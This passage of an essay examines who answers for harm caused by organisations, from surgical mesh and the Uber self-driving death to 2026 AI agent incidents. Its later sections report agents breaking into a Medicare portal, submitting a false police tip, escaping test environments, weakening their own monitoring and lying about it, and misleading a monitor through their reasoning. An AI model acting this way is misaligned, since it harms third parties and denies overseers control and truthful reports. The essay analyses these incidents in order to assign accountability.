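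Wailling, Marshall and Wilkinson (2019), in *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh*, report that more than 600 people told their stories. Of these, 246 spoke in 32 "listening circles", and most of the others told their stories online or in private meetings. The ministry's chief medical officer and chief nursing officer took part. From August, officials from other bodies attended too, including the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), which pays for treatment injuries. The organizers used four questions: who had been hurt and what they needed, who was responsible and what their obligations were, how to put things right, and how to prevent the harm from happening again.

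In an earlier survey of 423 people, very few wanted formal penalties for the health professionals responsible. Most preferred to tell their stories to those responsible and have the harm acknowledged and put right. This is good evidence that many injured people want more than punishment. But the ministry ran the survey to find out who was interested in sharing their stories, so it may have attracted people who already liked the idea. And people who are reluctant to punish their surgeon might not excuse a manufacturer or a senior official.

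In this process, senior officials did only part of what the method would require of executives. They faced the people harmed, and most participants felt heard, according to the 2020 evaluation by Wailling and colleagues, who had also helped run the process. But the patients gave most of the accounts, and the officials mostly listened instead of explaining their own conduct. The organizers told participants that the circles were neither an inquiry nor a complaints process, and that nobody would act on individual cases there. People could still complain separately to ACC or the health complaints watchdog.

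The 2019 report mostly named organizations as the responsible parties, including ACC, Medsafe (the regulator of medical devices), hospitals and the ministry itself. Survey respondents had also named mesh manufacturers, but the report's summary of responsible parties omits them. Because the report did not trace particular decisions to particular officials, the question of whether any of them should leave hardly arose. Mesh Down Under's statement on the report, *Surgical Mesh Restorative Justice Report Finally Released*, supported the process but quoted the complaint that "no one is taking responsibility".

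Repair began slowly. In November 2019 the responsible bodies held a workshop that produced 19 actions, but when researchers surveyed patients in mid-2020, most knew little about any progress and many doubted that their needs would be met. Covid-19 caused some of the delay. ACC later apologized and, according to Inside Government, agreed to reassess any mesh claim it had declined before 28 October 2020, which was a gain for people who had received nothing. In December 2021, the Ministry of Health's *Hearing and Responding to the Stories of Survivors of Surgical Mesh* (2021) said that work on the agreed actions was continuing.

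The ministry led the group responsible for carrying out the 19 actions, although it was one of the bodies that had to put things right. A parliamentary committee or an independent commissioner with a deadline and the power to summon officials might have got faster results without making the circles less humane.

### Dialogue for the powerful, discipline for everyone else

The main objection to extending the method to executives is that they may get a conversation while everyone else gets a disciplinary hearing. Laufer and Strudler raised a similar concern in *Corporate crime and making amends* (2007). They observed that American regulators were diverting more and more companies from the courts by asking senior managers to apologize, cooperate, pay restitution and promise to behave better. Boeing's 2021 agreement with prosecutors was a similar deal.

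Mersey Care avoided the problem by starting with staff. A company that held restorative meetings for directors while still suspending technicians would deserve the criticism. Dekker writes in his checklist that more powerful people in an organization find its retributive system more just. This may be because it seldom applies to them. If so, many executives will readily agree to a restorative process for themselves and see no reason to change the retributive one for their staff.

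Braithwaite has supported restorative justice for decades, but he admits that companies have often abused it. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (Braithwaite, 2022), he recounts how the drug company Pfizer signed three successive "integrity agreements" with the American authorities and offended again in between. It then signed a deferred prosecution agreement over alleged corruption in eight countries, and in 2020 prosecutors opened another investigation into possible breaches. An Australian royal commission found that regulators' negotiated settlements with banks had been consistently lenient. Companies also offer up scapegoats. In earlier research on the drug industry, Braithwaite found three companies with what he calls a "Vice President Responsible for Going to Jail".

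Braithwaite answers that dialogue works when something worse will follow if it fails. A regulator starts with a meeting and a voluntary agreement to repair the harm, and keeps prosecution and tougher sanctions for those who refuse or cheat. Before punishing anyone, the regulator can also "widen the circle", as Braithwaite saw when he was a regulator in Australia. When a chief executive refused to cooperate, the regulator brought in the chair of the board, who was shocked by the cover-up. She fired the chief executive and agreed to do more than a court would have ordered.

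Fisse and Braithwaite (1993), in *Corporations, Crime and Accountability*, address scapegoating by making the company do some of the investigating. The law would require managers to use the company's own disciplinary system to work out who was responsible at every level and what should happen to them. If they only blamed a junior employee and made a vague promise, the authorities could treat that response as a further fault and impose a heavier sanction. Braithwaite adds that the chief executive should almost always have to answer, at least for running a company whose procedures failed. This would make it harder for executives to use a systemic explanation as an excuse, because the company would have to list the decisions behind the system.

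The threat must be credible, though. Suppose an honest account would cost the fuel company's chief executive £300,000 in lost bonuses, while a court case would cost her £2 million. If she cares only about money, she will cooperate when the chance of being taken to court for refusing is above 15% (£300,000 / £2 million). If regulators take only one refusal in 50 to court, refusing costs her £40,000 on average, so she will stay silent.

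Braithwaite does not think every executive needs to face such a strong threat, because the regulator can move on to someone easier to persuade, such as a chair, an auditor or an insurer. He cites research on oil pollution at sea, in which rules aimed at shipping companies failed almost completely, while rules aimed at the firms that insured and certified their ships were 98% effective. However, he describes only one case in which involving more people led to a chief executive's dismissal, and he took part in it himself.

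A bigger difficulty is that he and Fisse wrote about crime. When a dangerous decision breaks no law, as with BP's cost target, a regulator has little to threaten executives with if they refuse to explain it. The method would work better where executives already have a legal duty to answer serious warnings, because refusing could then be an offence in itself.

Private bargaining also carries risks for the accused. Parker (2009) notes in *Negotiating Enforcement and Sanctioning in Regulatory Capitalism* that critics have called negotiated settlements both too soft and too harsh. A firm that fears prosecution might accept terms that no judge would impose, or blame an employee who has no lawyer present. Braithwaite therefore wants courts to review a significant share of restorative agreements for fairness.

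An Australian court case recently combined a restorative meeting with a conviction. In 2020 the state-owned Forestry Corporation of New South Wales felled protected trees on the land of the Gumbaynggirr people. The case included a restorative conference with Gumbaynggirr representatives, according to Environmental Justice Australia. *Landmark court ruling orders $450,000 compensation for cultural harm to Gumbaynggirr peoples* (Giorgianni, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the court convicted the corporation and ordered it to pay A$450,000 to an Aboriginal corporation for restorative justice activities and repair. The process took almost six years. Because the conviction was against the corporation, the case does not establish whether a court could get an individual executive to explain herself in the same way.

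## The Uber self-driving car death and who answered for it

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the fullest account of the crash, found fault with both Vasquez and the company.

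### What the software and the driver did

The car, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, was travelling at 44 mph when its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely.

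The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding one would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. It delayed braking for one second without alerting Vasquez. Uber had built in this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently, and relied on the driver to take over in a real emergency. Even after the delay, the car did not brake hard, because Uber had programmed it to do so only if that would prevent a crash, not if it would merely make one less severe. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

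Removing the delay alone would not have helped much, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to below 30 mph.

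Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and did not look up until 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

Vasquez told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records contradict this. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on her company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If they were right, a work program helped distract her, which would count against Uber. She pleaded guilty, so no jury decided whether their account was true.

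### The company's decisions

The NTSB describes several decisions that made the car more dependent on Vasquez and made it less likely that anyone would notice if she stopped watching the road.

| Uber's decision or practice | Reason it gave | What it changed after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed emergency braking, and did not brake hard if a crash was unavoidable | False alarms could cause violent manoeuvres | Removed the delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash |
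| Switched off Volvo's automatic braking while its own system was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities |
| Cut the staff in each car from two to one in autumn 2017 | A new tablet made it easier to record problems, and the company could run more cars | Put two people in each car again |
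| Rarely checked video of its drivers | None recorded | Installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor |
| Had no safety department and gave the head of operations the safety manager's duties | None recorded | Created a separate department under an experienced safety manager |

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with all these changes in place, so it evidently had alternatives before the crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph and might have had more trouble at the old limit of 45 mph.

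The decision to put one person in each car is the hardest to defend. Uber said cost was not a factor, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). But running more cars with the same staff lowers the labour cost per mile, and employees told Wired that company leaders had demanded they "crush miles". Jonathan Barentine, who trained the drivers, called the targets "pretty purposely outrageous goals" and said his colleagues in training were very uneasy about the change to one person per car.

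Uber also had evidence that drivers were not coping. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone ban, even though it seldom checked the videos. Wired attributes the infrequent checks to busy schedules and the rapid increase in miles. Uber fired nine of the drivers and retrained the others. Two of the fired drivers told Wired that they would not have picked up their phones with a colleague beside them. They had an obvious reason to say so, but Uber could have considered whether working alone contributed before treating each case as one person's lapse.

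On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and lawyers. He wrote that some of the car drivers seemed poorly trained and urged the company to put a second person back in every car and cut the number of cars. Executives could hardly have hired and trained the extra staff in five days, but they could have suspended testing, as they did the day after Herzberg died.

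The NTSB did not establish who at Uber decided to remove the second person or what that executive knew. It attributed the decision to the Advanced Technologies Group, the division that ran the tests, and the company's failings to its "inadequate safety culture", a phrase that had already proved vague at Texas City. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive who had treated self-driving cars as essential to Uber's survival, lost his post a few months before the second person was removed. Both he and his successors could therefore say that someone else had made the decision.

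The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight. The website Visual Expert argues that this ranking contradicts the agency's own finding that people are very bad at supervising automation. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because failing to stay alert is different from choosing to watch a show. But the NTSB also called her distraction a "typical effect of automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and a company should plan for typical behaviour.

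Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, applied the same idea to the managers. In a statement attached to the report, he wrote that the crash was predictable and that Uber had removed the second person from the car partly because everything was going so well.

### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

The local prosecutor's office in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). To avoid a conflict of interest, it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the county attorney in Yavapai County. In a one-page letter dated 4 March, Polk (2019) wrote, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She recommended that an expert analyse what the driver could have seen, then returned the case to Maricopa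 County, since clearing Uber had removed the conflict.

Polk made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its report, so she did not have its full analysis of the company. She may have thought Uber had broken no rule. Federal standards did not require automatic braking, and Arizona did not require companies to submit a safety plan before testing self-driving cars with someone inside. Vasquez, by contrast, had apparently broken Uber's phone policy and a state law against watching video while driving. Polk did not explain her reasoning, so this is only a guess, and nobody can check whether she considered the staffing decision.

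Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that with only one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

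The prosecutor's description of the driver's job was not quite true. Uber also expected her to record unusual events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. A second person had done this until autumn 2017. The description better fits the role after Uber changed it in response to the crash. None of this excuses the driver for watching a television show, but it was a reason to look more closely at whoever had designed the job.

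Uber faced some consequences. According to Fortune (2019), it settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme. Arizona's governor also barred it from testing there. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that in 2020 Uber announced the $4 billion sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up. But no executive had to explain the staffing decision in a criminal court. A trial might have changed that, since Vasquez's lawyers could have tried to call Uber's managers as witnesses.

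### Was Vasquez a "moral crumple zone"?

The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had only limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the system and, in effect, the company behind it.

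Porter and colleagues call the criminal outcome an example of a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of Elish's idea, because Vasquez alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. They add that she had certainly been negligent.

Her degree of control fits Elish's idea less well. The idea applies most clearly to someone who could not realistically have intervened, such as a driver whose car hands back control half a second before a crash. Vasquez would probably have had time to brake if she had been watching. But Uber had made her attention almost the only safeguard, in a job where attention predictably fades. Google had tried a similar arrangement with its own employees in 2013 and ended it within weeks, after some of them typed on their phones or slept while the cars drove on the highway.

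James Reason's substitution test does not settle how much this excuses her. Other Uber drivers used their phones, but the two Wired describes had taken photographs, which is less serious than streaming a show for a whole trip. Uber rarely reviewed the videos, so nobody knows how many others did what she did. The company's poor oversight may therefore have deprived her of evidence for her defence.

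Vasquez took the criminal punishment for the crash, but that did not shield Uber from public criticism. After Polk cleared the company, the NTSB published a detailed account of Uber's failings from its systemic investigation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez ten months later and did not use what the investigation had found about Uber's decisions.

### Cruise and the punishment of concealment

Senior managers lost their jobs after a crash involving Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

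California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and Cruise dismissed nine other senior managers in December. A law firm hired to investigate found that staff had played regulators a video of the crash, sometimes over a faulty internet connection, without mentioning the dragging. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to deceive them.

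In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Prosecutors charged the company but no executive.

These cases suggest that concealment is easier to punish than risky design. A prosecutor can compare a false report with the video, and the report has a date and usually an identifiable author. To prosecute Uber over its staffing, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the staffing caused the death and decide how much risk a company may take with a new technology, neither of which is necessary when the charge is a false report. Likewise, the only criminal charge against Boeing was for deceiving the FAA.

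Two crashes are weak evidence, though, and they differed in other ways. Cruise had no driver in the car to blame, and California regulated testing more strictly than Arizona. California also suspended Cruise's permit partly over the safety of its cars.

Punishing concealment is worthwhile because investigators depend on honest reports. But if regulators punish little else, a company can take large risks as long as it describes them accurately afterwards. The NTSB's recommendations would partly fix this problem by requiring developers to submit a safety plan for evaluation before testing on public roads. Regulators could then act against a developer whose plan was missing or false before anyone was hurt. When the NTSB reported in 2019, submitting a safety assessment to the federal government was voluntary. Only 16 developers had done so, while 62 had permits to test in California.

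### Responses to other AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, offers wider evidence. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed its 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports to see who responded. Both the developer and the organization using the system were known in 71.5% of incidents, but only 48 incidents had a report the database's editors had tagged as a response.

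Knowing who was responsible did not reliably bring more accountability. Incidents in which one known organization had both developed and used the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the user was known made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. These percentages imply that about 4% of the first group had a response, compared with about 15% of the second.

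The comparison is less surprising because deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) featured in most incidents with no known party, and the tagged "responses" often came from victims, parents and legislators demanding action. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports were official responses from a developer or user of the system, the kind the editors had originally meant to record. The figures therefore measure public reaction more than accountability in Mark Bovens's sense.

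Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the database also has a strong sampling bias. It relies on news reports, almost all in English, and journalists favour surprising or controversial events. A few prolific contributors submitted many of the reports, and the editors began tagging responses only in 2023. The percentages therefore don't measure how often AI companies respond to harm in general.

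Among the incidents that drew a response, Richards and colleagues found seven in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. In three of them, legislators held the company to account, partly through existing trade and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. This fits the Uber case, in which the responsible company was known but no court or regulator made its executives answer for the staffing decision.

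Because the Tempe crash was a transport accident, a public agency could obtain the car's data, interview staff and publish what it found, which helped accountability. Richards and colleagues note that most incidents in the database have no such investigation, so outsiders often cannot tell which decisions led to the harm or who made them.

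## Leadership decisions behind the AI agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or misused other people's computer systems. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Public agencies investigate air crashes and chemical explosions, but none has a standing responsibility to investigate incidents involving AI agents. Most of what outsiders know about the decisions behind these incidents therefore comes from the companies.

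### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI assigned an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

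In November a minister gave the Australian parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which drew on those documents. Details of the contacts between organizations on 15 and 22 September come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

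| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breached the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach while reviewing old agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia read the email during a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the flaw in the portal and told the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that handles cyber security |
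| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. It found the breach only because it had begun checking old runs after two of its models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share code.

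The 29 days matter because the portal still had the flaw, and anyone else who found it could presumably have used it too. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Some facts did take time to establish, such as whether the agent had seen patients' records. But OpenAI could have warned Services Australia about the flaw in August and sent the rest later.

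A public inbox is a normal place for an outside researcher to report a security flaw, but OpenAI used one to report a break-in by its own agent. It also had better contacts. The company is involved in building a huge data centre on the edge of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, in September, before the breach became public. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach, but the public record does not establish whether Altman knew about it by then.

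### The hearing of 6 October

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations on 23 September. He also told Altman directly that he was disappointed by the late notice, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). OpenAI apologized five days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it wrote that one way it will "take accountability" is by helping Australia develop practical approaches to such incidents. This is an offer to help with prevention on terms OpenAI can set, and it does not oblige anyone to explain a decision.

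The hearing came closer to accountability as Mark Bovens defines it. On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Kwon in Sydney, and he began with an apology. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He promised that the company would notify affected parties immediately, even if its information was incomplete. It would also monitor training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. The government was considering whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, so the company could also face consequences.

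But the committee heard from only one OpenAI executive, Kwon, whose job is strategy. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Altman declined to appear. Pearlman thinks Kwon's seniority showed that OpenAI was serious, but that Altman would have attracted more coverage. Losing Altman's testimony probably matters more than losing the publicity, because only he can say what he knew when he met Marles. Towards the end of the hearing, an opposition MP asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI. Neither Information Age nor Pearlman reports that Kwon identified who had let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet.

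### Anthropic's October report

Three days after the hearing, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes Claude exploiting a software flaw on a server, submitting a sensitive form, and bypassing restrictions on data and on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

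The best-known case happened on 18 July. Anthropic had set a model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, writing as a possible witness. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

Anthropic attributed the false tip partly to the model, which it said should not have submitted the form, and partly to the instructions Anthropic had given it. Those instructions told Claude not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Almost any person with those instructions would know not to invent evidence about a murder, so the gap does not fully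 explain the model's behavior. But someone at Anthropic chose to send the model to random live pages, where it was likely to eventually come across a form with real consequences.

Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic published its report 11 days after the discovery, so most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew about the tip. OpenAI, by contrast, knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling anyone affected.

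Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, also appeared before the Australian committee on 6 October, between the company's discovery and its report. He said that Anthropic would have told the government about such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". It would be useful to know whether Anthropic had told the Philadelphia police about the false tip by then.

Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This was a substantial step because it stopped a whole kind of testing instead of only correcting one test's instructions.

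### Which decisions leaders made

Executives did not necessarily make each of these decisions themselves, but they were responsible for who did.

| Decision | OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Anthropic and the false tip | What the public record leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on live systems | Let an agent without the usual safeguards reach real websites | Sent a model to random live pages without forbidding it to submit forms | Who approved these tests, and whether anyone objected |
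| Monitoring | Found the breach only by reviewing old runs | Found the tip in its logs after 72 days | Whether an automatic monitor raised an alert at the time |
| Staffing and computing power | Later spent more than $500,000 a day reviewing past runs | Had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring | How many people were responsible for watching these particular tests |
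| Release timing | Was testing an unreleased model | Was using a model already on sale | Whether deadlines for new products affected how staff ran the tests |
| Disclosure | Told Services Australia at least 29 days after finding the breach | Published its report 11 days after finding the tip | Who decided when to tell the people affected |

The questions for leaders, which adapt Dennis Thompson's criteria and Diane Vaughan's proposal, help show how serious these decisions were.

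OpenAI's leaders probably did not know about the breach in June. Whether that excuses them depends on what they knew about the danger. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If staff noticed any of the May cases at the time, leaders had a warning before the Medicare breach. If nobody noticed them until the later review, the company was not watching its agents closely enough. Either would weaken the leaders' excuse under Thompson's criteria.

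Both companies controlled the model, the task and the connection to the internet. Services Australia controlled its own portal, so it shares responsibility for the flaw. It also took five days to confirm what OpenAI had told it. Kwon sensibly suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites. But if the breach required both the flaw and the agent, the flaw does not reduce OpenAI's responsibility on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

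The leaders also had alternatives. A developer eventually has to test a web-browsing agent on real websites, because copies cannot reproduce everything the agent will encounter. But it could first limit the agent to reading pages, or have a person approve anything the agent sends. Either precaution would have slowed testing, and a company that runs billions of tests could not have a person watch them all. It could still reserve live access for the few tests that need it.

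Anthropic's treatment of warnings is harder to defend than its original decision about the webpages. On 30 July, it had reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. A partner company had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense". It had generally reviewed only a sample of test records after the fact.

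Anthropic responded by pausing cybersecurity tests, building a system to block dangerous actions as they happen, and setting stricter rules for its partners. Yet it apparently left live internet access on for some other tests until the autumn. In September it reported that a scan of 481 million records had found no further cases as severe as the earlier ones. A committee could ask whether the scan covered the test with the police form, or whether Anthropic left out the false tip because it considered it less serious.

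Anthropic has admitted to the kind of resource mismatch that Vaughan wanted regulators to look for. By spring 2026 its staff were creating training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns, faster than its systems could check them. In April the company froze changes to these environments for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Some problems remained after the freeze because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

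Kwon told the committee that the share of OpenAI's computing power devoted to alignment, meaning work to make models behave as intended, had "substantially increased" to a "low double-digit percentage". Without the earlier figure, the size of the increase is unclear. The $500,000 a day for reviewing past runs, or more than $180 million a year at that rate, shows that OpenAI could fund this work once its leaders treated the problem as urgent, but not how much would have been enough to prevent the breach.

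On this evidence, OpenAI's leaders can be criticized most clearly for the 29 days, and Anthropic's for the live access that continued after July. Neither criticism is enough to call a particular executive reckless. Nobody has published a document from either company like the engineer's memo in the fuel depot example.

### When the developer investigates itself

A company that investigates its own incident decides which records to search, what to publish and whom to name. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, and said that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after more tests, Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. It said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.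 It had also found a fourth incident that its first search missed.

The correction reflects well on Anthropic's honesty, but for about six weeks outsiders had little way to find the mistake. The company also writes almost entirely as "we". Its statement about a single layer of defence describes a choice but doesn't identify who made it, so a committee would not know whom to question. A company that publishes more about its mistakes also gives critics more to use, so judging developers only by what they admit would reward those that disclose the least.

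Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examine the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, and employees may share confidential information with it. An outside investigation like this is much better than a report by the company alone, although METR depends on access that Anthropic chose to give.

Outside organizations can also contribute to an incident. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of a test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so it had its own decision to explain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report, so readers can compare two accounts.

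According to Fortune (2026), no American statute required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days to report the most severe ones. If a 15-day limit for reporting the Medicare breach had started on 12 August, it would have expired two weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

### "The model did it"

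In these incidents, unlike the accidents at Texas City and Zeebrugge, an AI model was one of the contributors. Claude and OpenAI's agent chose steps that nobody had asked for, so "the model did it" is true. But a model cannot answer for its conduct in the way Bovens requires, because although it can produce an explanation, a committee cannot dismiss, fine or publicly embarrass the model.

The model's explanation may also be wrong. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The model's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automatic monitors into treating the real internet as a simulation. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that one of OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Investigators can use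 a model's account as a clue, but they need to check it against records of what the model did.

Explaining a model's behavior also involves examining the decisions of the people who trained it. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to its incidents, because some environments reward a model for cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it misbehaved more than Anthropic's ordinary models did. This supports a link between training and reckless conduct, though Anthropic could not find a single root cause for what Mythos 5 did.

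Leaders therefore have to answer for what they knew about a model before they let people use it. Anthropic had described milder versions of the same recklessness in reports on earlier models, but its tests before release did not reveal how severe the problem was in Mythos 5. In a simulation of one of the incidents, which Anthropic built afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Anthropic says such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and that its released models have safeguards the tests lacked. Even so, executives who have seen the 30% figure could not call similar conduct by those models unforeseeable.

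### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, three days after Kwon's apology, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job.

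Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing the policy and what the researchers shared. A company has good reasons to protect some information, such as details of an unfixed flaw in someone else's website. If the researchers knowingly shared such information against a clear rule, dismissal could be fair. If the rule was vague, or impossible to follow while working with an outside evaluator, more of the fault would lie with the organization under James Reason's decision tree. Anthropic's agreement with METR avoids some of this uncertainty by stating that employees may share confidential information.

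The OpenAI researchers lost their jobs for allegedly sharing information in the wrong way. The company's leaders had shared information with Australia too late, and neither Information Age nor Pearlman mentions a penalty for any of them. Kwon partly attributed the delay to the "novelty of this situation". If novelty is a reason to be lenient with an executive who told a government too little, it should also count in favour of a researcher who may have overshared with an evaluator.

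Executives decide what a company's policies are, and OpenAI evidently had no effective rule requiring it to warn a victim promptly. This weakens a defense OpenAI could offer, that its researchers broke a policy and its executives did not. The fuel company's technician and chief executive differed in the same way as OpenAI's researchers and executives.

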